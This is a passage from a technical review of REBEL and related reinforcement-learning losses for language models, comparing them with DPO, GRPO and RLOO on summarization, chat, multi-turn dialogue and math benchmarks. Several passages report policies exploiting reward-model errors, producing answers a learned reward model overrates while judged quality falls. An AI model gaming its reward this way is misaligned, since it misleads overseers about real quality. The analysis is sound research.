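These experiments tested REBEL's loss without the rest of the algorithm. Each run used a fixed dataset and a fixed reference model, as in the first round of REBEL, and never sampled new responses from the improved policy. The results therefore do not contradict those on summarization, where REBEL sampled from the current policy throughout. However, they conflict with Gao and colleagues' first-round result for Llama 3, in which REBEL beat DPO by 48.3% to 44.9% on the same training data.

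*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* argues that losses based on pairs can lower the probabilities of both responses and shift probability to responses outside the data, as in the earlier example with the worthless response C. This could explain QRPO's lead, but not why REBEL did worse than DPO, which has the same weakness. The step size η may be part of the reason, because its best value for REBEL depends on the scale of the reward. The ArmoRM averages in these tests all lie between 0.12 and 0.20. That scale does not affect DPO, so nine settings may have been enough to tune DPO but not REBEL.

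REBEL avoided a length bias that appeared with DPO. In the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses tended to have higher implied rewards, calculated from their log-ratios, under DPO and SimPO but not under REBEL and QRPO. ArmoRM was trained to counteract a preference for length, and the proposed explanation is that some of this correction is lost when its scores are converted to win–loss labels. Even so, REBEL's length-controlled win rates were no better than DPO's.

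## Ablations of step size, reward gaps and choice of pairs

REBEL's results could come from its step size, its use of numerical reward gaps, or the responses it pairs. Gao and colleagues varied the step size on summarization and trained Llama 3 with a different way of choosing pairs. Other groups have compared the squared loss with DPO more directly.

### Step size on summarization

Gao and colleagues trained the 2.8B summarization model with four values of η and kept every other setting the same. The last column gives the shared objective used earlier to compare REBEL with PPO.

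| η | Win rate (%) | Reward | KL | Reward − 0.05 KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55.5 | 1.37 | 10.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 59.9 | 1.60 | 14.2 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 62.5 | 1.76 | 16.9 | 0.92 |

The win rate is highest at η = 1, by 7.7 points, and Gao and colleagues conclude that η needs tuning. But the four runs also ended at very different KL divergences from the starting model, and ranking them by win rate, reward or KL divergence gives the same order. The table therefore doesn't show whether η = 1 did best because it is a better step size or because it moved the model further. Separating the two would require comparing the runs at equal divergence.

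The differences are much smaller on the shared objective. The starting model scores −0.38, so the run with η = 0.3 achieved about 90% of the best run's improvement. Between these two runs, reward rose by 0.058 for each extra unit of KL, barely more than the penalty of 0.05 per unit.

It is also odd that the run with η = 2 ended much closer to the starting model than the run with η = 1. If every regression were exact, all four values of η would lead to nearly the same policy, because the second penalty determines where the updates settle and η affects only how fast they get there. Even with η = 0.3, 229 exact rounds would cover 97% of the distance. The large differences in the table must therefore come from regressions that training left incomplete. But even with incomplete regressions, a larger η should take the policy further, because it weakens the quadratic term that holds the policy back.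 The cause of the reversal is unknown, though variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it, because the standard deviation of the KL divergence at η = 1 was only 0.6.

### A step size of one million

Gao and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1, which they say gave the best results in all their experiments, from language to images. This contradicts their settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were η = 1,000,000 in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third.

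If R is the relative reward of a pair and D is the difference between its two log-ratios, the expanded REBEL loss from the comparison with NPG is proportional to

−R·D + D²/(2η) + a constant

The quadratic term restrains the linear one, and the two balance at D = ηR.

The balance point depends on the scale of the rewards. The Llama 3 runs used unnormalized scores from ArmoRM, the reward model whose average scores were between 0.12 and 0.20 in the independent chat comparison. Suppose the scores of the two responses in a pair differ by 0.05.

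| Round | η | Target for D | Share of the initial gradient left at D = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99.995% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 50% |

The policy cannot reach the first target. If the whole gap came from one response of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length in these runs, the probability of each token would have to change by a factor of about e^49 on average. The quadratic term therefore has almost no influence in the first round, and the loss is effectively −R·D. Each step in that round has the form of a two-sample RLOO update, except that the pairs are not independent samples.

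A loss of −R·D has no minimum, because the policy can always widen the gap further. The optimizer limits how far it moves. The runs used a learning rate of 0.0000003, a tenth of the rate for summarization, and made one pass over the data. The UltraFeedback prompt set has about 64,000 entries, so with batches of 128 a round takes roughly 490 steps. AdamW typically changes a weight by no more than the learning rate in each step. With the learning rate's warm-up and decay, a weight can move by about 0.00007 in a round. Since AdamW also cancels constant factors in the gradient, η = 10^9 would have given almost the same first round as η = 10^6.

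If the assumed gap of 0.05 is about right, the policy can reach the target of 5 in the third round, so the loss works as a regression again. The falling values of η thus change the algorithm from one round to the next, and comparing rounds also means comparing step sizes.

A large η can be reasonable when reward gaps are small. With η = 1 and a reward gap of 0.05, the target for D would be only 0.05, and the policy would hardly change. The right η depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing η by ten leaves every target the same. The advice to start at η = 1 suits reward models with gaps of around one or more. But the first Llama 3 round provides no evidence about regression toward a reachable target, which is the part of REBEL that the theory describes.

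### Reward gaps against binary labels on Llama 3

For the Llama 3 runs, Gao and colleagues generated five responses to every prompt in the dataset, scored them with ArmoRM and paired the best with the worst. They trained DPO for one pass on the same pairs that REBEL used in its first round, which came from the starting model. They sampled new responses for REBEL's second and third rounds. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user prompts, and the academic average covers the same six tests as in the OpenChat experiment.

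| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Academic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 8.11 | 68.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 8.13 | 68.4 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 | 8.07 | 67.8 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 | 8.01 | 67.9 |

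(The introduction to the REBEL paper quotes other figures for Llama 3, including a length-controlled win rate of 30.1% and an MT-Bench score of 8.16. They match no row of the results and probably come from an older version of the experiment.)

After one round, REBEL is ahead of DPO in every column. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the finer information in reward gaps. The lead is 3.4 points in length-controlled win rate, but only 0.2 in raw win rate and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives each raw win rate a standard error of about 1.7 points. Each method has one run. The published settings for the chat experiments don't include DPO's, so it is unclear how well DPO was tuned.

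The comparison also tests the effect of weighting pairs by their reward gaps, a narrower question than regression against classification. With η at a million, REBEL applies this weighting throughout the round, so a pair with a gap of 0.10 counts five times as much as one with a gap of 0.02, whereas DPO initially weights them equally. If the small lead is real, this difference in weighting is the most direct explanation.

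Changing the training data raised DPO's length-controlled win rate about five times as much as switching from DPO to REBEL did. Gao and colleagues cite a rate of around 28% for DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original preference pairs, compared with 44.9% on the new pairs. The labels changed along with the responses, so not all of the roughly 17-point gain comes from sampling the model's own answers.

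AlpacaEval scores rose in the second round and then leveled off, while later rounds brought Arena-Hard down from 34.5 to about 30 and TruthfulQA, one of the academic tests, from 51.8 to 49.8. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the prompts, which were the same in every round. The policy may also have begun to exploit errors in ArmoRM. These runs set γ to zero, so nothing in the reward kept the policy close to the starting model. The length correction added 6.5 points in the first round but only 1.5 in the second, which suggests that the answers grew longer. Since η also changed each round, we can't tell from these runs which factor caused the decline.

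### The same squared loss on fixed data

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) studies the same squared loss with a fixed dataset and reference model. Its method, reward model distillation, trains a reward model on human preferences and then fits the policy's log-ratios to that model's reward gaps.

Their argument against binary labels starts with a flaw in DPO. Suppose each response appears in only one pair, as is common, and the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair separately. The DPO loss is then lowest when the losing responses have zero probability, whatever the penalty weight. The winning responses only need a probability above zero, so a policy can approach the minimum while moving nearly all its probability to text that isn't in the data. Numerical reward gaps prevent part of this, because fitting a finite gap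 never requires a probability of zero.

That protection is incomplete because both responses in a pair can still become rare, as in the earlier example with the worthless response C. At η = 1,000,000, REBEL loses even this protection because its target is so large that it is effectively infinite.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a small PaLM 2 model. They trained an "oracle" reward model and used it both to relabel the human comparisons and to score the final policies. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. In the relabeled data as a whole, among pairs with a clear difference in length, the longer summary won 61% of the time. For each training set, they fitted a new reward model to the biased labels and distilled it.

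When the longer summary won half the time or less, distillation beat both DPO and IPO by a statistically significant margin. Distillation with a single reward model was also the best method when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. The reward model was trained on the same biased labels that DPO used, so it had no extra information about the oracle. Distillation's advantage must therefore come from how the reward model generalizes, smoothing over individual labels that DPO would fit one by one.

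Without an artificial bias, distillation's advantage over DPO almost disappeared. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons and tied the rest. Against the starting model, distillation won 65.6% and DPO 64.2%.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a paper from NVIDIA, reports a less favorable result for the squared loss. It uses one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, both to label the training data and to judge the results, so the evaluation measures what training optimized. The starting models are Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning. Each pair in the fixed dataset consists of the highest-scoring response to a prompt and a random one.

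The paper compares two ways of fitting reward gaps. One is the squared loss, which for two responses has the same form as REBEL's loss with a fixed reference model. The other converts the scaled reward gap into a win probability with the logistic function and trains the policy to match that probability. This is DPO with soft labels, and it becomes ordinary DPO as every reward gap goes to infinity. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model on held-out prompts from the training distribution.

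| Method | Responses per prompt | 8B (%) | 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed data | 2 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Soft labels, fixed data | 2 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Squared loss, fixed data | 2 | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Squared loss, fixed data | 4 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| Squared loss, new samples | 4 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Soft labels, new samples | 4 | 78.6 | 85.7 |

On fixed pairs, the squared loss trails DPO by 7 to 10 points even though it uses exact reward gaps from the judge itself. Soft labels use the same gaps and come close to DPO but do not beat it on these prompts. On AlpacaEval prompts, soft labels are 1.2 points ahead of DPO at 8B and 1.3 behind at 70B. So the reward gaps add little here, and the shape of the loss matters more.

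A likely reason is that a few pairs with unusually large gaps can dominate the squared loss. At the start of training, a pair with a scaled gap of 10 has ten times the gradient of a pair with a gap of 1. With soft labels the ratio is only about 2.2, because a win probability cannot exceed 1. The independent chat comparison, in which REBEL's loss mostly trailed DPO on fixed data, is consistent with this explanation. Gao and colleagues' first Llama 3 round is the exception, but it used a step size at which the loss was no longer really a regression.

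At 8B parameters, training on new samples raised the squared loss's win rate from 60.1% to 77.9%, a larger gain than any change of loss produced. At 70B, the gain was only 2.4 points. With new samples, the algorithm takes one gradient step on each batch, which makes it equivalent to RLOO, and the paper reports a run that collapsed partway through. Training with soft labels remained stable in all runs.

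### When the reward model is wrong

The reward model's errors affect both reward gaps and binary labels computed from the same model, but in different ways. Suppose the true gap is 0.02 and the model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The label will be wrong about 34% of the time, and DPO gives a wrong label as much initial weight as any other. The numerical gap is correct on average, and its weight is usually small. Reward gaps are therefore better than labels for close pairs when the errors are random.

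If a reward model makes a large, systematic error, such as greatly overrating long answers, the squared loss trains the policy to fit the whole exaggerated gap. A binary label limits the damage from any one pair, though it still pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

The consequences are worse when the policy generates its own data. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* repeats its runs with new samples but replaces the judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs. At 8B, the win rate falls to 57.3% for both the squared loss and soft labels, 13 points below plain DPO on the original pairs. At 70B, both end up just under 53%, compared with 81.7% for DPO. During training, the learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell, because the policy was producing answers that the learned model overrated.

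The success of Fisch and colleagues in distilling from a learned reward model need not contradict this, because they never let the policy sample new responses. On their fixed dataset, the reward model scored only responses similar to those it was trained on. When the policy does sample new responses, each improvement moves it toward ones the reward model has not seen. REBEL usually combines fresh samples with a learned reward model, so it is exposed to this problem. The drop on Arena-Hard after the first Llama 3 round may be an example.

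The NVIDIA paper also finds steady gains from repeated rounds with a 70B model, up to a 93.8% win rate on AlpacaEval prompts after three rounds with soft labels and new samples. But the same model supplied the rewards and judged the results. This test can show that training raises the reward, but it would not reveal a decline like the one on Arena-Hard.

Fisch and colleagues propose using several reward models. They trained five on subsets with different length biases and, for each small batch, fitted the policy to whichever model it already matched best. They also added a penalty that keeps the reference model's typical responses likely. This version did particularly well when the training data favored short summaries, and the policy often matched reward models with the opposite bias. On the Helpfulness data it won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. An ensemble of checkpoints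 from one training run did not help, so the models have to differ in their errors, which is easier to arrange when the bias is already known.

### Which responses to pair

Gao and colleagues write that pairing the best of five responses with the worst helped in experiments because it widens the reward gap. They published no run that shows this. They label the Llama 3 experiment an ablation of batch size and sampling, but it contains no run with random pairs or small batches. The OpenChat experiment used random pairs and small batches, but it also differed in starting model, reward model, prompts and step size.

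If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst of five responses is 2.3 standard deviations, about twice the average gap between two random responses. When η is very large, the gap is also the pair's weight in the gradient, so choosing the best and worst responses roughly doubles the average weight.

Pairing the best and worst responses in each group doesn't necessarily produce more useful pairs per generated response. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and half of all responses are correct. Random pairing turns 100 responses into 50 pairs, of which 25 on average contain one correct and one wrong answer. Groups of five make only 20 pairs, but about 19 of them are mixed. If only 1% of responses are correct, both methods produce about one mixed pair per 100 responses. In these two cases, picking extremes saves training time because it computes gradients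 on fewer pairs, but it doesn't use reward queries more efficiently than random pairing.

Pairing the best response with the worst also makes the reward gaps more similar in size. Under the same normal distribution, the standard deviation of the gap is 76% of its mean for random pairs and 37% for best-against-worst pairs. Binary labels then lose less information, since most pairs have a clear gap of similar size. The Llama 3 comparison may therefore understate how much reward gaps would help with random pairs, whose gaps vary more.

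The best choice of pairs also depends on the relative costs of labeling and generation. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, consider the case where human labels cost much more than generated text. They propose generating a large pool of responses from the starting model and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators. Because the pool exists before anyone has given feedback, the selection can't use rewards. The model is then trained on the labeled pairs with DPO.

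Han and colleagues base their selection rule on the theory of experimental design. Each possible pair carries information about certain directions in the policy's parameter space, and an information matrix sums these contributions over the chosen pairs. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best KL-regularized one. The bounds depend on the choice of pairs only through this matrix, so one can choose pairs by optimizing it. The proofs assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that the Bradley–Terry model generates the labels. In tests on synthetic problems, IMDb film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, the rule needed fewer labels than common heuristics.

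By the same reasoning, a human label is more informative on a close pair than on a best-against-worst pair, all else being equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a pair with win probability p has an information weight of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even match and only 0.018 when the reward gap is 4, since the outcome is then almost certain in advance.

For REBEL's squared loss with equally noisy rewards, every pair has the same weight in the information matrix, which is the sum of (s − s')(s − s')ᵀ, where s and s' are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Rewards do not appear in this matrix, so this criterion favors pairing the responses whose gradients differ most, whatever their rewards. Using only the best and worst responses also gives no direct information about the other three, which the algorithm has already generated and scored.

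These calculations assume that training reaches the regression's minimum. When η is so large that only the −R·D term remains, pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing, and the choice of pairs determines the direction of the update, not only its accuracy. Pairing the best response with the worst suits that regime. Gao and colleagues did not test whether it would help a REBEL run with a reachable target.

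## Experiments on multi-turn dialogue and reasoning

All the experiments described so far scored one response to one prompt. In a conversation, a reply also influences what the user says next and how the exchange ends. In reasoning tasks, a response can run to thousands of tokens, so generating the training data can take up most of the training time. REBEL's developers adapted their loss to both settings, and other groups have tested closely related losses on reasoning.

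### Training on the last reply

A simple way to apply a single-response method to conversations is to take recorded dialogues, treat everything before the final reply as the prompt, and train only that reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024), whose seven authors had all worked on REBEL, describes how this leads to covariate shift, a mismatch between training and test inputs. The earlier replies in a recorded dialogue come from some other model, but in use, the model has to continue from its own replies. If it makes a mistake in its second reply, for example, it may never have practiced recovering from a similar one.

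Training only the last reply also doesn't teach the model to write replies that help in later turns. A question that clarifies what the user wants, for example, is useful only if it improves later answers.

### The REFUEL loss

Their algorithm is called REFUEL, for "regressing the relative future". It assumes that a reward model scores only the complete conversation. Let s be the conversation up to the user's latest message. Let Q(s,y) be the expected final score if the model replies with y and the current policy π_t writes all its later replies. With Q in place of the reward, the KL-regularized update becomes

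π_{t+1}(y|s) ∝ π_t(y|s) exp(η Q(s,y))

Subtracting the equations for two replies cancels the partition function, as in REBEL. But Q is an average over every way the conversation might continue, so nobody can compute it directly.

REFUEL estimates the difference between two values of Q by finishing the conversation twice:

1. Choose a turn at random and let the current policy converse with the user up to that turn.
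2. Sample two replies, y and y', to the same conversation s.
3. Continue from each reply to the end, with the current policy writing the model's side, and score the complete conversations c and c'.
4. Fit the policy by minimizing

( (1/η) [ ln π_θ(y|s)/π_t(y|s) − ln π_θ(y'|s)/π_t(y'|s) ] − [ r(c) − r(c') ] )²

The second continuation is easy to produce because a language model can restart from any point in a text. The scores r(c) and r(c') are random samples with averages Q(s,y) and Q(s,y'), so their difference is an unbiased estimate of the difference in future reward. Least squares fits the average target, so with unlimited data the noise does not change the solution.

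Suppose a clarifying question leads to a successful conversation 70% of the time and an immediate guess 40% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Sampling one continuation of each gives a reward difference of 1, 0 or −1, with probabilities of 42%, 46% and 12%. The average is the true difference, 0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.67, so it takes many pairs to see that the question is better. The estimate also depends on the current policy. If the model can't yet make good use of the user's answer, the question will get little credit.

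After T rounds over conversations of H turns, at least one policy is worse than a comparison policy by at most order H√(1/T) + H√(C_s C_y ε), where C_s and C_y measure the coverage of the comparison policy's conversations and replies.

Gao and colleagues also prove that, for policies with fixed features, the regressions can succeed under a weaker condition than the standard analysis of NPG requires. The features have to predict only the differences in future reward between replies to the same conversation, rather than the future reward itself. If some conversations end well and others badly whatever the model says, the policy doesn't have to represent that.

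### Conversations with a simulated user

The main experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with rewards from ArmoRM and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulating the user. The opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, and conversations had up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the starting model on 500 test prompts, separately for each turn.

The baselines differ in whether they learn from recorded histories or the model's own conversations, and in whether they train only the last reply or replies at every turn. In each row below, the model samples its own replies for the turns it trains on. The figures are win rates against the starting model, in percent.

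| Model or training method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| DPO, last reply, recorded history | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO, last reply, own history | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
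| DPO, every turn, recorded history | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, last reply, recorded history | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, last reply, own history | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, every turn, recorded history | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

REFUEL uses the REBEL loss at every turn of the model's own conversations, so the last four rows compare ways of collecting data. Switching to the model's own history and training on every turn each raise the average by 2.7 points, and doing both raises it by 5.1. The gain comes in the later turns. On the first turn, REFUEL ties one other version of REBEL and trails the rest.

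With the data held fixed, the choice of loss matters less. REBEL's average is within 1.5 points of DPO's in all three matched pairs, and slightly lower in one. Using the numerical reward gaps therefore adds little here, which is consistent with the mixed results on single-turn chat.

The same experiment compares REBEL directly with RLOO on the same task, which the REBEL paper did not do. When training covers only the last reply and the model generates the preceding conversation itself, REBEL averages 54.2% and RLOO 48.0%. But 48.0% means that training with RLOO made the model slightly worse, so those runs may have had poor settings. REFUEL generates conversations for the entire dataset before training on any of them. If the RLOO runs did the same, most of their updates used data from an earlier version of the model, which plain RLOO does not correct for.

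Gao and colleagues emphasize that their 8-billion-parameter model beats Llama-3.1-70B in long dialogues, but it leads only at turns four and five, by 4.2 and 3.2 points, and the larger model leads by 4.6 points on average. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so neither late lead is clearly more than noise. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer public model of the same size as the starting model, comes within 1.2 points of REFUEL on average without this training.

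The experiment also involved no people. REFUEL was trained and tested with the same simulated user, Llama-3.1-70B, so it could have learned habits that suit that model but not a human. The 70B model had no such training, and its simulated user was a copy of itself. GPT-4's preferences may also differ from those of someone who took part in the conversation.

A second experiment used the human questions from recorded dialogues, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and the best version of REBEL won 80.2%. On UltraInteract, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. REBEL also beat RLOO in all six matched comparisons, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Training every turn on recorded histories worked badly on UltraInteract, where REBEL won only 34.4% of comparisons and RLOO 33.3%. Because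 both methods failed, the cause is probably in the data. It is unclear why the same approach worked with the simulated user.

### A*-PO on mathematics problems

REBEL needs two responses per prompt, which takes a lot of compute on reasoning tasks. A*-PO, by Brantley and colleagues, five of whom had worked on REBEL, avoids this with two stages. Before training, the first stage computes a baseline for each problem from eight of the starting model's responses. The second stage trains on one new response per problem in each round.

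The main test used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The models had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. A prompt and its response could total up to 1,024 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO and REBEL used two responses per prompt. Each cell below lists results for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models in that order. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks, and memory is the peak share of GPU memory used during weight updates.

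| Method | Accuracy (%) | Hours | Memory (%) | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.4 / 37.8 / 48.7 | 10.8 / 13.6 / 20.5 | 42.6 / 55.0 / 92.8 | 0.151 / 0.111 / 0.133 |
| GRPO | 33.5 / 38.6 / 49.1 | 15.0 / 18.3 / 20.2 | 42.2 / 49.8 / 77.8 | 0.091 / 0.102 / 0.172 |
| REBEL | 33.2 / 39.8 / 50.2 | 10.3 / 12.9 / 14.7 | 63.3 / 74.3 / 98.8 | 0.098 / 0.099 / 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 33.6 / 38.9 / 50.3 | 6.9 / 8.8 / 11.0 | 41.6 / 49.3 / 76.6 | 0.069 / 0.082 / 0.078 |

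All four methods scored far above the untrained models, which averaged 25.2%, 31.9% and 38.9%. The differences between methods are small. On the 500-problem MATH benchmark alone, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. REBEL is about a point ahead of GRPO at the two larger sizes and 0.3 points behind at the smallest, which suggests that the pairwise loss works about as well as the standard methods on verifiable rewards.

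A*-PO's advantage is speed. Including its first stage, A*-PO took about half as long as GRPO and about two-thirds to three-quarters as long as REBEL. The claimed memory saving of more than 30% holds only against REBEL at the two smaller model sizes. Compared with GRPO, A*-PO saves less than 2% of memory.

REBEL used the most memory because the implementation processed both responses in one update. The loss doesn't require this. For each pair, the gradient is a single number multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Software could first compute both log-probabilities and that number, then process the responses one at a time. This would take an extra pass through the network but much less memory.

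GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage with only two responses per prompt. If the policy solves a problem 75% of the time, both answers are correct or both are wrong in 62.5% of pairs, and those pairs give no signal. With eight responses per prompt, only about 10% of groups give no signal. A*-PO gets a signal from every response because its baseline for such a problem is about 0.88, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.12 and a wrong one has −0.88. REBEL's first step on each batch has the same weakness as GRPO with two responses.

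Brantley and colleagues attribute A*-PO's low KL divergence to its fixed anchor at the starting model. But their regression used η = 1,000, which makes the anchor's pull weak. A*-PO also made half as many updates as GRPO, which alone could have kept the policy closer to the starting model.

To test longer responses, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a context of 16,384 tokens. REBEL ran out of memory. The other three methods raised average accuracy on four competition benchmarks from 15.2% to nearly the same level: 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. Training took 49 hours with A*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO. PPO solved 55.0% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 50.8% for A*-PO, but the difference is only five problems.

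In an ablation with the 3B model, accuracy rose with the number of responses in the first stage and leveled off at eight. In theory, many more could be needed, because one term of the performance guarantee shrinks only as the fourth root of that number. Halving the term would take 16 times as many responses. The first stage also shows which problems the starting model never solves, and dropping those with no correct answer in eight attempts cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy. GRPO could use the same filter, so this saving is not an advantage of regression.

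### Training on responses from an older policy

Large training systems often generate responses and update weights on separate machines, so the policy has changed by the time a response reaches the trainer. The number of updates in between is called the policy lag. Generation and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even when the weights are identical.

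The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two policies. This ratio becomes unreliable for long responses. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the log-ratio of a 1,000-token response has a standard deviation of 1.6, so the ratio is often off by a factor of five. A regression loss contains the log-ratio directly and doesn't need this weight. With an exact baseline, the KL-regularized update gives zero loss on every response, whichever policy generated it.

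Ritter and colleagues, four of whom had worked on REBEL, based OAPL on this property. In OAPL, the older copy of the model that generates the responses also serves as the anchor until the next scheduled update.

OAPL was more accurate than GRPO on all three competition mathematics benchmarks, both on single attempts and when the best of five or ten attempts counted. Each method was run three times, starting from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. OAPL updated the copy of the model that generates responses every 50 steps, while GRPO used responses at most one step old and corrected for differences between the generation and training software. OAPL also remained stable with updates every 100 steps.

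Both methods start from the same model and train on the same data, but the reported accuracies are averages of each run's highest score on the test benchmarks. This overstates both results and favors methods whose scores fluctuate more. The two methods also differ in their loss, anchor and update schedule, so the result supports OAPL as a whole more than the squared loss alone.

GRPO's policy lost most of its randomness during training, while OAPL's did not. Ritter and colleagues attribute this difference to OAPL's infrequent updates and KL penalty, and they think the extra variety explains OAPL's better results over many attempts. Training on old data could have this effect even without the penalty. When a policy trains on its own latest responses, an answer that becomes more likely also appears more often in the data, which reinforces it again. When a fixed copy of the policy generates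 the data, that feedback stops until the copy is next updated.

Their second test used the programming model DeepCoder, which other developers had trained with a variant of GRPO. OAPL started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and used only two batches of data:

1. The starting model wrote eight responses to every prompt in DeepCoder's dataset. After removing prompts with no correct response, OAPL trained on the rest for one pass, about 400 gradient steps.
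2. The resulting model wrote new responses to 4,000 of the prompts, and OAPL trained on these for four passes.

On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the model trained with OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder at every number of attempts tested. OAPL used about 200,000 generated responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or 580,000 if each of its shorter early responses counts as half.

This is the largest reduction in samples reported for any method in the REBEL family, but it comes from a comparison with DeepCoder, a finished model whose developers had not tried to minimize the number of responses. Ritter and colleagues also chose the best of four checkpoints by their scores on the test problems. They could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so their model matches a lower figure that they measured themselves. Showing that the loss caused the reduction would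 require training GRPO on the same 200,000 responses with the same filter.

The abstract gives the lag as more than 400 gradient steps and 100 times that of earlier approaches. The lag builds up during the pass, so the average is about half the maximum. The comparison is with asynchronous versions of GRPO. In the REBEL paper's Llama 3 experiment, each round trained for roughly 490 steps on responses generated at its start, so the original method had already worked with a lag of this size by the same count.

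It is less clear that OAPL tolerates old data because of the regression. As explained earlier, its large η puts the targets far out of reach, so the quadratic term has little influence. That term matters more for long responses, however. In a response of 16,000 tokens, a 1% drop in each token's probability lowers the log-ratio by about 160, close to the target of −195 for wrong answers in a group of eight with one correct. A run without the quadratic term would show how much it contributes.

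Sakhi and colleagues, who did not work on REBEL, show that a squared loss doesn't guarantee stability. With its original baseline, OAPL became unstable or produced less varied outputs when the penalty was weak or the data were old. Their version, which uses a shifted mean reward as the baseline, was less sensitive to both conditions. Since the two versions have the same squared loss, how well the method handles old data must depend heavily on the baseline.

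### Reusing old responses

A method can save samples by training repeatedly on old responses, if those responses remain useful. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in distillation, where a student model learns from a larger teacher. Its loss regresses the student's log-probability for each token onto the teacher's, but uses no reward.

One version of the algorithm makes a single update on each batch of responses, and another stores all past responses and keeps training on them. The single-update version needed more than 40 batches to reach its final performance on mathematics problems, while the version with storage needed about 10. The version with storage also did about as well using only the first quarter of the batches as ordinary distillation did using all of them.

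This is a cleaner test of data reuse than the comparison with DeepCoder, because the two versions differ mainly in how often they train on each response. But reuse is easier in distillation, where the teacher provides a fixed target for every token, than in REBEL, where each response receives only one reward and the anchor moves every round. Li and colleagues also replaced the squared loss with a penalty that grows more slowly for large errors, which suggests that extreme values were a problem for them too.

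REBEL could reuse old pairs in principle if it recomputed the anchor's log-probabilities each round, but the published experiments generate new responses in every round.

### Regression on the mean reward

Among researchers who did not work on REBEL, Xu and colleagues ran the most informative comparison on reasoning. They tested the squared loss with the group's mean reward as the baseline. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

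Each batch contained 16 responses to each of 512 problems, and training split the batch into 16 gradient steps. The maximum lag was therefore much smaller than in OAPL's experiments. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts per problem. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies its probability ratios and clipping to whole responses instead of tokens.

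| Method | 7B (%) | 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient on new responses only | 18.5 | – |
| Regression on the mean reward | 17.6 to 19.6 | 42.6 to 44.0 |

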